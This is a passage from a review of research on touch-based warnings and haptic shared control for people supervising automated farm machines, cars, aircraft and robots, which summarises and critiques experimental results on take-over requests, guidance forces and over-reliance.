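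The same group had published two earlier papers, one at a 2025 IEEE conference and one in an IEEE journal in 2026. Wang and colleagues cite both as showing promise for hazard detection, but quote no detection rates from them. By their account, both papers measured awareness but not workload, and tested the vest only alongside visual information. Neither paper could therefore show whether the vest is enough without screens.

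### Warnings for supervisors of farm machines

In a doctoral thesis at the University of Manitoba, *Assessment of Warning Modalities for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, Ezeagba (2025) tested whether people understood warnings correctly. Participants sat in a tractor cab inside a laboratory. They used one monitor to search the internet for answers to farming questions, as a farmer might while a machine works by itself. A second monitor below it showed a simulated autonomous crop sprayer.

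In one experiment, 25 people received warnings about the sprayer's nozzle, its boom (the arm that carries the nozzles) or its tank. The visual warning was the letter N, B or T, in green if the part was working normally and red if it was not. The sound warning gave the same letter in Morse code, and its pitch indicated the part's state. The tactile warning gave the Morse code through a vibrating wristband, and the vibration frequency indicated the state. Participants then picked the machine's state from a list of six. A second experiment, with 25 new participants, used the same letters with three levels of urgency and nine possible answers, such as stopping at once to unblock a nozzle or checking it at the next refill.

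| Warning | Machine's state correct | Urgency correct | Average time to judge urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 145 of 150 (97%) | 201 of 225 (89%) | 7.0 seconds |
| Sound | 130 of 150 (87%) | 139 of 225 (62%) | 10.8 seconds |
| Touch | 114 of 150 (76%) | 113 of 225 (50%) | 10.6 seconds |

Tactile warnings produced the lowest accuracy in both experiments, and 84 per cent of participants in each preferred the visual warnings. One participant said of the wristband, "I wasn't always sure what the vibration was trying to tell me." The statistical tests treated all answers as independent although each participant gave many, but the gap between visual and tactile warnings is wide enough that this probably does not change the ranking.

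These results show more about Morse code than about touch in general. In Morse, T is one long pulse, N is a long pulse and a short one, and B is a long pulse and three short ones, so a person who misses the short pulse of an N will read it as a T. Participants also had to judge the frequency of the vibration while decoding the letter, whereas a coloured letter stays on the screen and needs no decoding. For the first experiment, the thesis gives the two frequencies as 40 and 50 kilohertz, which is far above what skin can feel and presumably an error for hertz.

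The Cranfield vest instead used vibration mainly to show where a hazard was. Other research suggests that touch is better suited to this. *Sensing What You Do Not See* tested a vest that warned people of objects approaching from outside their field of view. Detection was better and reactions were faster when the location of a vibration carried the meaning than when its pattern did. The Cranfield code for the car relied on location alone. The drone code also used location, but the place on the chest or abdomen stood for height, which the wearer had to work out.

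Ezeagba also compared warnings that paired a visual message with either sound or vibration. In one experiment, 25 people responded to sprayer warnings in a quiet cab and with recorded combine harvester noise. The thesis reports that vibration had a significant advantage over sound in the quiet cab but not in the noise. The average response times do not support this difference, since vibration was faster by 34 milliseconds in the quiet cab and 36 in the noise. Both gaps are too small to matter to someone supervising a sprayer, though 76 per cent of participants preferred the version with vibration.

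The last experiment gave the opposite result. Thirty people supervised two simulated cultivators and a planter while harvester noise played throughout, and a strap around the waist delivered the vibration. The 25 participants without farming experience took 5.3 seconds to respond when a sound accompanied the visual message and 6.0 seconds when a vibration did. They understood the warnings equally well with either, choosing the right state about 90 per cent of the time with vibration and 89 per cent with sound. The difference in response time was not significant for the five farmers, but five people are too few to establish much.

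That is much better than the 76 per cent for the wristband alone, though the comparison is rough because the equipment, machines and participants were different. The most likely reason for the difference is that a coloured message on the screen stated the problem, so the vibration only had to make people look.

### Touch as an addition to sight

*Comparing the Effects of Visual-Auditory and Visual-Tactile Feedback on User Performance* (Burke and colleagues, 2006) is one of two meta-analyses that cover a wider range of tasks. It pooled studies that added sound or touch to visual feedback. As Wang and colleagues summarise it, adding touch improved performance, most of all under high workload. Ezeagba cites the meta-analysis as evidence that vision with touch works better than vision with sound. The thesis's last experiment is an exception, at least among people without farming experience.

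Wang and colleagues cite Burke's findings in support of multiple resource theory. Those findings concern touch added to sight, so they apply mainly to the condition that combined the vest with the screens and offer less support for switching the screens off. Like the theory, they also apply better to a supervisor's busy moments than to the quiet hours in between.

Wang and colleagues cite the other meta-analysis, *When to Use Vibrotactile Displays?* (Chai et al., 2022), for the point that vibration can convey several distinct types of useful information. But in Ezeagba's experiments, people often could not decode such information while doing something else. When the wristband signalled both the faulty part and the urgency, they chose the right answer only half the time. A safer design for someone supervising several machines would use vibration to indicate a direction or prompt them to look,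 and show the details on the screen.

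## Vibration cues for drivers of automated cars

In a car that drives itself for part of a journey, vibration can keep a driver who is reading or playing a game informed about the road ahead. It can also tell the driver to resume control because the automation has reached its limits, a signal researchers call a take-over request. The driver should be able to carry on reading or playing after an informative cue, but must stop at once for a take-over request.

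Take-over requests matter most at Level 3 of SAE International's driving automation scale, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car can drive anywhere). A Level 3 car does all the driving under certain conditions. The driver may look away but must take over when the car requests it. A Level 4 car depends much less on the driver, though some designs may still hand over control.

### Keeping a distracted driver informed

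*Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021), a doctoral thesis at Rice University, tested whether people could learn what lay ahead from vibrations on the arm while they played Fruit Ninja, a phone game in which players swipe the screen to slice flying fruit.

Pandey first looked for vibration patterns that people could tell apart. Fourteen students wore an armband with two small motors, spent ten minutes learning seven patterns, and then tried to name each one while playing. With the motors that Pandey went on to use, they were right 80 per cent of the time, against 14 per cent for guessing. Pandey kept the five patterns with the best average recognition across two types of motor. But on the chosen motors, students recognised one of the five, quick pulses on one motor and then on the other, only 64 per cent of the time, no better than the two patterns that Pandey dropped. Pandey knew that people confused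 it with another pattern, but went ahead because the COVID-19 pandemic might have worsened and stopped the experiment.

The main experiment had 136 participants, all students aged 18 to 24 with a driving licence. Pandey discarded the data of two who had played the wrong version of the game. The participants watched a recorded drive from behind an unconnected steering wheel and pedals. The car met five hazards: an accident, a traffic jam, roadworks, an animal on the road and a closed road. Half the participants felt a vibration 25 seconds before each hazard, with a different pattern for each type, and the other half felt none. Some participants answered SAGAT questions during pauses in the drive and the others at the end.

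| Average per person | With cues | Without cues |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards identified, out of 5 | 4.33 | 3.25 |
| Looks up at the road in 16 minutes of driving | 36 | 134 |
| Games played | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Game score | 120 | 109 |

Participants identified more hazards with the cues, a large effect by convention (Cohen's f = 0.42, where the threshold is 0.4). The small difference in game scores was not significant. Participants who felt the cues mostly disagreed that they were disruptive, with ratings of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

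Pandey concludes that vibration can maintain a driver's situation awareness without interrupting the game. This is a broad claim, because the hazard test may have been largely a second test of whether people remembered the code. Participants with cues identified 87 per cent of the hazards, and the first group of students had recognised the same five patterns 86 per cent of the time. Roadworks, which had the confusing pattern, also produced the fewest correct answers.

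The cues helped less with the detailed questions. Pandey compared the groups on three levels of situation awareness for each of five hazards, and the cues gave a significant advantage in 5 of the 15 comparisons. Pandey's explanation that this is partly due to the small number of answers to each question is fair. But a vibration that means "accident ahead" also carries no information about which lane is blocked or how fast the traffic behind is moving.

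The two groups were also questioned at different times. For the group with cues, the screen went blank 20 seconds before the hazard, when participants had just felt the answer on their arm. For the group without cues, it went blank one second before the car reacted, so participants had to have looked up in time to see the hazard. This makes it hard to say how much of the difference between the groups reflects better awareness of the road.

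How often participants looked up is the most important result for safety. Those without cues looked up about once every 7 seconds, and those with cues about once every 26 seconds. A car at 120 kilometres per hour covers almost 900 metres in 26 seconds. Pandey treats fewer looks as a sign that people could concentrate on the game. They are also a sign that people relied on the cue, and a driver who relies on it has little chance of noticing a hazard that the car has missed. But participants without cues still failed to identify about a third of the hazards, so looking up often did not protect them well either.

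Nobody had to take over in the experiment, so it did not test whether better-informed drivers would have driven better. Pandey cites a more relevant study by Telpaz and colleagues, in which a vibrating seat showed drivers where other vehicles were approaching from. These drivers responded faster and more efficiently when they had to change lanes immediately after resuming control, and they scanned their mirrors more systematically.

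### From the request to the manoeuvre

After a take-over request, the driver has to look at the road, understand the situation and choose an action, move their hands and feet into position, and then steer or brake. *Comparing spatially static and dynamic vibrotactile take-over requests in the driver seat* (Petermeijer, Cieler and de Winter, 2017) tested whether a vibration could both alert the driver and help them choose an action by indicating which way to go.

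One simulator study tested 18 drivers aged 22 to 78 in a seat with 48 small motors, half in the back and half in the bottom. A static take-over request pulsed three times on the left or right of the seat, and a moving request swept from one side to the other. With each request, the automation switched off and a stationary car appeared 223 metres ahead, just under seven seconds away at 120 kilometres per hour. The driver had to change lanes in the direction of the vibration.

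Each driver completed three sessions. In one, they only reported the direction of the vibration, without driving. In another, they took over from the automated car. In the hardest, they also did a memory task until the takeover request came, listening to a series of digits and repeating each one two digits late.

| Session | Correct direction, static | Correct direction, moving | First turn of the wheel, static | First turn of the wheel, moving |
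|---|---|---|---|---|
| No driving | 94% | 89% | – | – |
| Take-over | 87% | 79% | 2.15 s | 2.29 s |
| Take-over after memory task | 81% | 74% | 1.97 s | 2.25 s |

Drivers turned the wheel about 0.2 seconds sooner when the request was a static vibration than when it was a moving one. The difference was 0.6 times the standard deviation of the drivers' individual differences (Cohen's dz), a moderate effect. The researchers had expected the moving vibrations to be easier to read. They suggest that drivers needed time to work out the vibration's direction, because a sweep to the left starts on the right of the seat and at first feels much like a static vibration there. The moving pattern also started with half as many motors. Meng and colleagues had earlier found faster reactions to vibrations moving towards the body, but their participants only had to brake, not identify a direction.

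A car at 120 kilometres per hour travels less than 7 metres in 0.2 seconds. The errors in direction matter much more. None of the differences in accuracy between sessions or patterns was statistically significant, but even in the best result with the car moving, drivers changed lanes in the wrong direction more than one time in ten. A driver who guesses the direction will be right half the time. If every driver who failed to read the vibration guessed, the 81 per cent accuracy for the static request after the memory task means that drivers read it about 61 per cent of the time. The equivalent figure for the moving request is 47 per cent.

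Petermeijer and colleagues conclude that seat vibration works as a warning but is not suitable by itself for a message such as "change lanes to the left". This agrees with what Ezeagba found when people tried to decode vibrations about farm machines. It is also a reason for caution about Pandey's experiment, where participants identified hazards accurately but could take their time and did not have to steer.

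### Adding vibration to other signals

The case for vibration is stronger when it accompanies a visual or sound signal. Yun and Yang (2020) compared takeover requests that used different combinations of the three. All three together worked best overall, and the visual signal alone worked worst. Adding vibration to a visual and sound warning made drivers react faster and change lanes in less time.

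*Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (Chu, Lo and Huang, 2026) tested whether vibration and a visual signal still complement each other when there is no sound. Forty people aged 18 to 44 rode in a simulated Level 3 car at about 97 kilometres per hour while doing a spoken puzzle. Roadworks then blocked their lane 4 to 7 seconds ahead, and they had to brake and move into whichever neighbouring lane was safer. Half wore earplugs and headphones playing white noise, but this made no significant difference.

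| Request | First movement of wheel or brake | Start of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Picture on the screen | 1.61 s | 2.50 s |
| Vibration in the seat | 1.65 s | 2.55 s |
| Both | 1.38 s | 2.13 s |

The type of signal accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in first reactions and 33 per cent in when steering began, after setting aside other sources of variation (partial eta squared). Drivers reacted no faster to vibration alone than to a picture alone, but they reacted faster when given both. Multiple resource theory predicts this gain for a busy driver, though a second signal also gives the driver a second chance to notice.

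The request was a plain alarm, an instruction to move left or right, or a signal showing the side on which another vehicle was approaching. When vibration alone gave the instruction, drivers took 2.94 seconds to start steering, the slowest result in the experiment. This delay did not occur when a green arrow appeared as well.

*Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026), the most recent meta-analysis, pooled 19 experiments on how quickly drivers respond to take-over requests. Drivers generally responded faster to vibration and other touch signals than to visual ones, especially when another task occupied their eyes. They often responded faster to signals on the hand than to signals through the seat, although this depended on the circumstances.

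The meta-analysis also found that combined signals can improve on touch alone. Lan also pooled 19 experiments in a 2025 University of Nottingham doctoral thesis, *Investigating the effect of haptic feedback-based takeover request in supporting takeover performance*, but found touch superior to combined signals. The advantage of touch over vision therefore looks more secure than any ranking of touch against combined signals, which may depend heavily on the signals chosen. Hong and Yang combined a light on the pillar beside the windscreen with a tone, a spoken message and a vibrating seat in *Effect of multimodal takeover request issued through A-pillar LED light*. They concluded that designers have to consider how the signals affect one another and test them in different take-over situations.

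### Is a faster take-over a safer one?

Most of this research measures how quickly drivers react, which matters because a driver who reacts too late will crash. But a take-over continues after the first turn of the wheel, and the drivers who react fastest do not always drive best afterwards.

In the experiment by Chu and colleagues, the plain alarm that combined a picture with vibration produced the fastest reactions but also the most violent manoeuvres. Peak acceleration from braking and steering together averaged 9.1 metres per second squared, close to what ordinary tyres can manage on a dry road. When the picture and vibration instead showed where another vehicle was approaching, drivers reacted more slowly, but the average peak fell to 7.6. The researchers suggest that knowing about the traffic helped drivers plan the manoeuvre. They recommend the plain alarm when there is very little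 time and the more informative message when there is more.

Drivers' performance also depends on how much warning they get. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites research by Sanghavi and colleagues, who found that drivers reacted fastest with three seconds of warning, but most safely and with the least effort with seven. Another study it cites found that situation awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds. A short reaction time may mean that the warning came too late, because drivers hurry when they have little time.

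In Petermeijer's experiment, drivers without the memory task began to turn the wheel 2.15 seconds after a static request, and the centre of the car reached the edge of the lane at 4.31 seconds. A driver who spent another second checking the mirrors would reach the edge at about 5.3 seconds, still more than a second before reaching the obstacle. With only three seconds of warning, even a driver who did not take that extra second would have less than a second left after starting to turn the wheel, too little to change lanes.

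Drivers in this experiment did not need to check their mirrors, because they knew in advance that no traffic would be nearby when a takeover request came. On a real motorway, a driver who starts steering after two seconds probably does not yet know what is in the next lane. Earlier research that Pandey summarises suggests that drivers need 7 to 12 seconds to regain situation awareness after a request, and up to 20 seconds to judge the relative speeds of the vehicles around them.

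A better test of safety would include traffic and record collisions, near misses and how long the driver took to settle into steady driving. It would also report how much response times vary, not just the average. Pandey cites Eriksson and Stanton's finding that people busy with another task vary more in how long they take to respond, so a car that allows enough time for the average driver may leave too little for the slowest. The same researchers found that people drove better after a take-over when they could choose the pace. That is possible when the car knows well in advance that it will have to hand over, for example before a motorway exit. The car can then give a series of warnings rather than a single alarm, and *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) supports using several senses for requests of this type.

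### False alarms, missed alarms and real roads

Average response times can also leave out drivers who do not respond. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) compared requests shown on a display behind the steering wheel with requests shown on a head-up display, in the driver's view of the road. Drivers missed 15 requests on the lower display and 3 on the head-up display. When the researchers counted each miss as a seven-second response, the longest time allowed, the average gap between the displays grew to 0.62 seconds. Studies that leave out misses would make the worse display look better than it is.

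In Petermeijer's experiment, one driver did not steer around the stationary car at the first request of a session, and the researchers left this take-over out of the analysis. The rate of one failure in 288 requests may not hold in ordinary driving, because the drivers had practised with a vibrating request beforehand and then received one about every minute and a half, whereas drivers in a reliable car might go months between requests.

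Vibration can alert a driver who is looking elsewhere, but the driver may not feel it. Some participants in the experiment by Chu and colleagues had difficulty feeling the seat vibrate, and the same vibration felt strong to some and weak to others. A thick coat or a rough road could make this worse. *Haptic Icons* describes a test of vibration patterns in a moving simulator that reproduced the noise and vibration of a real car. The chosen patterns still improved awareness and changes between driving modes compared with sounds. But in an older study on real roads, by Sayer and colleagues in 2005, several drivers found it hard to tell whether the seat was vibrating on the left or the right.

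The car may also fail to send a request when it should. Pandey describes an experiment by Merat and Jamson in which drivers of an automated car responded to critical events much later than people driving manually, even with an audible request. Merat and Jamson suggested that the drivers may have been waiting for the sound before they acted. Drivers could come to depend on a vibration in the same way. Pandey's own participants looked up much less when they had cues, and may have begun to depend on them within half an hour.

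The experiments by Pandey, Petermeijer and Chu contained no false warnings, so people had good reason to trust every vibration. A driver who has learned to brake and swerve at a buzz might respond to a false request by doing so on a clear road with other cars close behind. A driver who has felt many false alarms may instead ignore a real one, which would leave nobody driving if the automation switches itself off when it sends the request, as in Petermeijer's simulator. Experiments could test how drivers respond to unreliable requests by mixing false requests with real ones and leaving out some that the driver needs.

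There is little evidence from cars outside the simulator. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, includes 1,143 take-overs from four manufacturers. The average take-over time per manufacturer ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the overall average was 1.14 seconds. The average in 520 cases from the research literature was 2.72 seconds. The manufacturers' drivers were probably trained testers who were watching the road and expecting trouble, unlike an owner who is playing a game, so the difference does not show that people react faster in real cars than in simulators. The overall average is also close to the fastest manufacturer's, so most of the cases must have come from companies with quick times. The figures do not measure how well vibration works or how well the drivers controlled the car afterwards.

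## Feeling the automation's commands through the controls

In haptic shared control, operators keep hold of the wheel or stick while a motor moves it, and the vehicle follows the control's resulting position. Drivers who receive a take-over request, by contrast, have already stopped steering. Supporters of haptic shared control argue that feeling the automation steer keeps people involved in the task, so they notice the automation's mistakes sooner than people who only watch.

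### Force, stiffness and who wins a disagreement

In the simplest design, the motor acts like a spring that pulls the control towards the automation's target:

F = K · (x_target − x)

Here x is the position of the stick, x_target is where the automation would put it, and K is the stiffness in newtons per metre. If K is 200 and the stick is 3 centimetres from its target, it pushes on the hand with 6 newtons, about the weight of a 600-gram bag. If the operator yields, the stick moves to the target and the force falls to zero.

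Suppose a drone's software has missed a tree. Its target for the stick is the centre, which means straight ahead, while the operator is trying to move the stick 4 centimetres to the right. Muscles also behave roughly like a spring. If the operator's arm has a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre, the stick comes to rest where the two forces balance:

x = (K · x_target + K_arm · x_operator) / (K + K_arm)

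| Automation's stiffness (N/m) | Where the stick settles | Force on the hand | Force needed to hold it at 4 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 cm | 3 N | 4 N |
| 300 | 2 cm | 6 N | 12 N |
| 900 | 1 cm | 9 N | 36 N |

If the stick must be at 2.5 centimetres for the drone to miss the tree, the drone gets past with the softest setting and hits the tree with the other two, unless the operator pushes harder. But with a soft setting the operator may not notice the guidance at all, because at 100 newtons per metre a gap of 1 centimetre produces a force of only 1 newton.

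This is the weighted sum from shared autonomy again, with α equal to K / (K + K_arm). The software's share is a quarter in the first row and three quarters in the last. In haptic shared control, operators can change α at any moment by stiffening their arm. Tensing it to 900 newtons per metre against the stiffest setting would move the stick from 1 centimetre to 2, and would take an 18-newton push. *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) compared this with two other ways of changing who controls a car. In one, the driver pressed a button to take over, and in the other, the automation took over when it predicted a collision. With haptic shared control, drivers only had to tense or relax their muscles to change who was in control.

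Designs differ in how the guidance force grows. In *Selecting haptic guidance models in teleoperation*, Boulay, Vulliez and Daney (2026) used a stiffness of 600 newtons per metre to keep a remotely controlled robot arm on a path. The force reached the device's maximum of 12 newtons when the arm was 2 centimetres off the path, so an operator could override the guidance by pushing harder than 12 newtons. Another of their designs applied no force until the arm was 8 centimetres off the path, then a force that grew much more steeply. Both designs also included damping, which resists fast movement and keeps the stick from oscillating.

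### What the hand can learn from a moving stick

A supervisor who watches a vehicle sees the results of commands, while one who feels the stick gets the commands themselves, slightly earlier. Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024), in *Embodied Supervision*, worked out what this might be worth. Suppose someone uses a stick to set the speed of a cursor that follows a moving target, and pushes the stick in proportion to the distance left to cover. A supervisor can then estimate where the target is:

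target ≈ y + u / K_p

y is the cursor's position, u is the commanded speed and K_p is how strongly the person steering corrects for distance, which was 4.3 per second in the simulation. If the cursor is at 10 centimetres and the command is 8.6 centimetres per second to the right, the target is near 12 centimetres. In the simulation, this estimate was 30 per cent closer to the target than the cursor's position.

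They then tested ten people aged 20 to 26. An experimenter used a joystick to steer a cursor towards one of three moving targets, switching between them. The participant watched the cursor and targets on a separate screen and pressed a key to show which target the experimenter was following. In one condition, the participant's hand rested on a second joystick, linked by a bar to the experimenter's. In another, the participant could see this second joystick move but did not touch it. In the third, it was disconnected.

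| Condition | Time spent on the right answer | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hand on the moving joystick | 88.3% | 0.49 s |
| Watching the moving joystick | 84.7% | 0.56 s |
| No moving joystick | 86.6% | 0.61 s |

Accuracy differed significantly only between feeling the joystick and watching it. Feeling the joystick was not significantly better than having no joystick information, the relevant comparison for a supervisor who now has only a screen. Training may explain part of the result. Participants practised with a hand on the moving joystick and with the joystick disconnected, but not with watching it move, and some said that the sight of it distracted them. However, the experimenter tracked the targets less accurately when the bar linked the joysticks, because there was more weight to move. That made the task harder in both linked conditions, so the 1.7-point advantage of touch over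 no joystick may be an underestimate.

Gilbert's participants had to recognise an intention but never correct it. *Exploring Performance and Trust in Teleoperation*, a 2025 conference abstract by Papenmeier, describes an experiment in which participants did have to make corrections. Students with no experience of the system supervised a surgical robot as it moved rings from place to place by itself. They either only watched or also held the input device, which moved with the robot. In some trials the robot failed and the students had to take over.

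The students noticed failures faster when they were holding the device, but they did not finish the task any faster or more accurately. Similarly, drivers who react first do not always drive best afterwards. The abstract gives neither the number of students nor their reaction times, so the size of the advantage is unclear. Holding the device also took more effort. The students trusted the robot more and felt more in control of it, which may have had drawbacks as well as benefits. More trust is useful if the robot is reliable, but holding the device did not make it more reliable.

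### Keeping the pilot busy

NASA built the idea into its Haptic Flight Control System for highly automated aircraft. On airliners, pilots give commands with the stick, with knobs for heading and altitude, and by typing a route into a computer. With NASA's system, they use only the stick and throttle. The pilot points the aircraft at a stretch of the route and pulls a trigger, and the automation flies that stretch while moving the stick so that the pilot can feel its commands. At the end of the stretch, the pilot has to steer onto the next one and pull the trigger again.

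In *Towards an Improved Pilot-Vehicle Interface for Highly Automated Aircraft*, Schutte, Goodrich and Williams compared a simplified version with both full automation and flying by hand. The 24 participants, all men with between 50 and 300 hours of flying experience, each spent 12 hours in the study over two days. They were instrument-rated according to the abstract, but not according to the methods section. They flew a simulated regional airliner between airports on an invented island while looking for dots outside the window and doing sums.

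On one flight, the automation switched off without any alert. Pilots using the haptic system noticed after 26 seconds on average, and those using full automation after 117 seconds. With full automation, the aircraft kept turning in circles until the pilot noticed.

The evidence for this gap is weaker than its size suggests. The comparison uses 16 flights, apparently eight for each system, and the times under full automation had a standard deviation as large as their average. Schutte and colleagues report a significant difference, but a version of the test that allows for unequal variances gives a p-value of about 0.06 on the same figures.

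A more important problem is that the experiment did not isolate the effect of touch. Pilots with the haptic system had to steer through every turn and then re-engage the automation, so they discovered the failure when it would not re-engage. Pilots under full automation had neither task. Schutte and colleagues argue that pointing the aircraft at each new stretch keeps pilots engaged, and their result is better evidence for the benefit of this regular involvement than for the benefit of feeling the stick move.

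Their other measures are consistent with a modest benefit. Pilots answered 67 per cent of the SAGAT questions about the flight correctly with the haptic system and 62 per cent with full automation, but the difference was not significant. They reported less mental demand and effort than when flying by hand. For flying alone, 15 said they would choose the haptic system, 6 full automation and 3 flying by hand.

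### An unexpected slip on the seabed

*Haptic Shared Control in Deep Sea Mining* (Kang Wang, 2014; not the Wang of the Cranfield vest experiment), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared haptic shared control with supervisory control more directly. It tested 12 male students on a simulated 16-tonne tracked vehicle for mining the seabed. Each of two joysticks set the speed of one track, so participants steered by driving one track faster than the other. They had to follow a path, avoid 12 obstacles that appeared suddenly and count markers on a second screen.

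Each participant drove the route three times. Under manual control, the joysticks gave no guidance. Under haptic shared control, they pushed towards the speeds that would keep the vehicle on the path. Under supervisory control, the vehicle drove itself until the participant pulled back a joystick. Between obstacles, the vehicle stayed closer to the path as automation increased, with a typical distance of 0.45 metres under manual control, 0.35 under haptic shared control and 0.22 under supervisory control.

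At the end of the route, the tracks suddenly lost 20 per cent of their grip on one side and 40 per cent on the other. Participants had practised such a slip once but did not know when it would come. Because they might expect it on later drives, Wang analysed only each person's first slip, which left four people per condition. The vehicle strayed significantly further under supervisory control than under manual control. It tended to stray less under haptic shared control than under supervisory control, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.089).

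Wang concludes that haptic shared control improves performance while maintaining the operator's vigilance. The slip results point that way, but groups of four are too small to show that haptic shared control is as good as manual driving. But participants hit about 26 per cent of obstacles with haptic shared control, compared with 19 per cent under supervisory control and 15 per cent under manual control, though these differences were not significant either.

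The guidance was deliberately faulty at the obstacles. The software had no information about them, so the joysticks kept pushing the vehicle back towards the path. The joysticks also became stiffer as participants steered further from the path, which they had to do to avoid a collision.

Wang offers a different explanation for the collisions. The simulator showed each obstacle when it was seven seconds away. Participants who followed the guidance drove more slowly, at around 0.8 metres per second, so an obstacle appeared 5.6 metres ahead instead of the 7 metres at full speed, leaving the vehicle less room to turn. This could account for nine collisions under haptic shared control in which participants reacted too late for any steering to help, compared with one under manual control. But correct steering would have prevented another 27 collisions under haptic shared control, compared with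 19 under manual control, so faulty guidance probably contributed as well.

### When the guidance is wrong

Experiments with accurate guidance provide little evidence about this danger. In *Haptic Shared Control in Tele-Manipulation*, van Oosterhout, Wildenbeest and colleagues tested it by asking 14 people to use a force-feedback arm to insert a simulated welding tool into a tube 30 millimetres wide, with a clearance of 0.1 millimetres. The guidance was accurate on some attempts and off by 7.5 or 17.5 millimetres on others. The only camera view hid the error.

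Near the tube, the guidance had a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre. By the spring formula, someone holding the tool exactly in line with the tube would have felt a push away from it of 2.25 newtons with the smaller error and 5.25 newtons with the larger one. Accurate guidance improved performance, but wrong guidance could make it worse, depending on the size and direction of the error, mainly because the tool could jam as it went in. The same group had earlier found that guidance with a 7.5-millimetre error still led to better performance than no guidance on a similar task, so a small error does not necessarily cancel the benefit.

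van Oosterhout and colleagues had expected that people would detect wrong guidance more easily if the arm also let them feel contact with the tube more clearly. They found no evidence of this. That weakens the argument that touch keeps people aware of what the automation is doing. A push shows the operator which way the automation is steering, but the operator needs some other information to judge whether that way is right.

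Errors of this size are realistic. The equipment for replacing parts inside ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction, may bend 80 millimetres away from its computer model, and even a model updated in real time may be off by about 5 millimetres. In surgery, differences in anatomy limit how accurate the guidance can be (*An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework for Shared Control in Surgical Teleoperation*, 2026).

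Results from driving are similar. Pandey summarises a 2011 experiment by Mulder and Abbink, in which drivers with 1.4 seconds to avoid an obstacle hit it 15.2 per cent of the time with haptic shared control and 21.2 per cent without it. The experiment included both working and malfunctioning guidance, and the reduction in collisions presumably came from the working kind. Van Oosterhout and colleagues cite a driving study that deliberately used guidance that did not steer around obstacles, and drivers did worse with it than with no guidance.

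More recent experiments have looked at how people respond to conflict with the guidance. Boulay and colleagues asked people to steer a robot arm past obstacles to photograph plants on a shelf, as a worker in a vertical farm might, and analysed complete data from 20 of them. In two of the six layouts, the guidance ignored the obstacles. Participants trusted the guidance less in these layouts than in most of the others, and the average guiding force was higher because they had to push against the guidance.

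Boulay and colleagues suggest that software could monitor this force and change the guidance when the force rises. This would be useful, but a large force shows only that the operator's input conflicts with the automation's. If the software always gave way, it would also give way to an operator steering into an obstacle that only the software had detected.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested faulty guidance in a driving simulator at Delft. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 overtook slower traffic at 50 kilometres per hour. The automation followed a recorded path that, once in every automated drive, would have hit a motorcyclist. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation steered together throughout. In traded control, a light turn of the wheel by the driver switched off the automation's steering,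 which returned gradually after the driver let go.

With haptic shared control, drivers reacted sooner, by 1.3 standard deviations, and their shortest time to collision was slightly longer, by 0.35 standard deviations. Part of the difference in reaction time may come from how it was measured. With haptic shared control, the researchers counted a reaction as starting when the driver's force opposed the automation's. A driver who was only holding the wheel still would produce such a force as soon as the automation began to turn it, without noticing anything. Time to collision does not have this problem, so the smaller advantage is more trustworthy.

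These results look better for haptic shared control than those of Wang's obstacle experiment. One likely reason is that the drivers here had no second task and knew that the automation might cause a collision, so they were probably watching closely. The comparisons also differed. George and colleagues compared haptic shared control with another form of automation, while the collision rate in Wang's experiment looks worst when compared with manual control.

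Several drivers disliked forces that opposed them, and some felt that the automation was taking control away rather than sharing it. When the opposing forces were larger, drivers agreed less with the statement that the car understood their intentions. The car's path was fixed in advance in both cases, so it did not depend on what drivers intended. Drivers who reacted later to the failures also tended to report more control, so a feeling of control is a poor guide to how quickly someone will react to a failure.

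Conflict may also depend on who started the take-over. In a thesis at the University of Leeds, Maggi advises against assisting drivers who choose to take control, because the assistance might cause steering conflicts. Drivers who take over at the system's request benefit greatly from assistance, since they have been less engaged in driving.

Another remedy is to weaken the guidance when the software's confidence is low. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, did this for a remotely controlled robot arm with software that predicts which object the operator wants to grasp. While confidence in the prediction is low, the arm only resists movement, and it resists least in the direction of the predicted object. Once confidence passes a threshold, the arm pulls toward that object, more strongly as confidence rises. In their user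 studies, people performed better with this system than with ordinary shared autonomy or no assistance.

This helps only if the software's confidence falls when it is wrong. The automation in the crawler and in the simulated car had no information about the hazard, so the hazard would not have lowered its confidence.

### After-effects and reliance

Guidance can also cause trouble when it stops. In another driving simulator, 32 people kept a car in its lane at 100 kilometres per hour with several kinds of steering guidance. Near the end of each seven-minute drive, the guidance switched off without warning just before a curve. The table shows the furthest that drivers strayed from the centre of the lane on that curve and on an identical one earlier in the drive.

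| Guidance | Earlier curve, guidance on | Later curve, guidance off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 m | 0.46 m |
| Only when more than 0.5 m off centre | 0.42 m | 0.46 m |
| Continuous | 0.34 m | 0.56 m |
| Continuous, twice as strong | 0.27 m | 0.68 m |

The strong guidance helped drivers most while it was on, but it also left them worst off when it switched off. They then strayed significantly further than the same people did on their drive without guidance. They recovered quickly, and straying 0.68 metres would not take an average car out of a lane 3.6 metres wide, but the road had no other traffic.

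Some drivers resisted the strong guidance and others almost let go of the wheel. Letting go completely would have kept the car an average of 0.16 metres from the centre of the lane, closer than the 0.23 metres people managed without guidance, so good lane keeping did not show that the driver was steering. In a pilot test, van Oosterhout and colleagues noticed that several people were resting their arm on the guidance, which carried about half of the arm's weight. A person with a hand on the control can feel the automation, but may be leaning on it rather than checking it.

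Guidance that acts only when the car drifts seems to solve this problem. It prevented large errors about as well as continuous guidance did, and drivers coped just as well when it was gone. But most drivers did not notice that it had switched off, because it had applied no force for nearly all of the drive, whereas drivers with continuous guidance usually did notice. For drivers to feel a failure at once, the guidance has to apply a force whose absence they will notice. The experiment lasted only minutes, too short to show how much drivers would come to depend on that force over months of driving.

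## Touch feedback for steering drones and groups of robots

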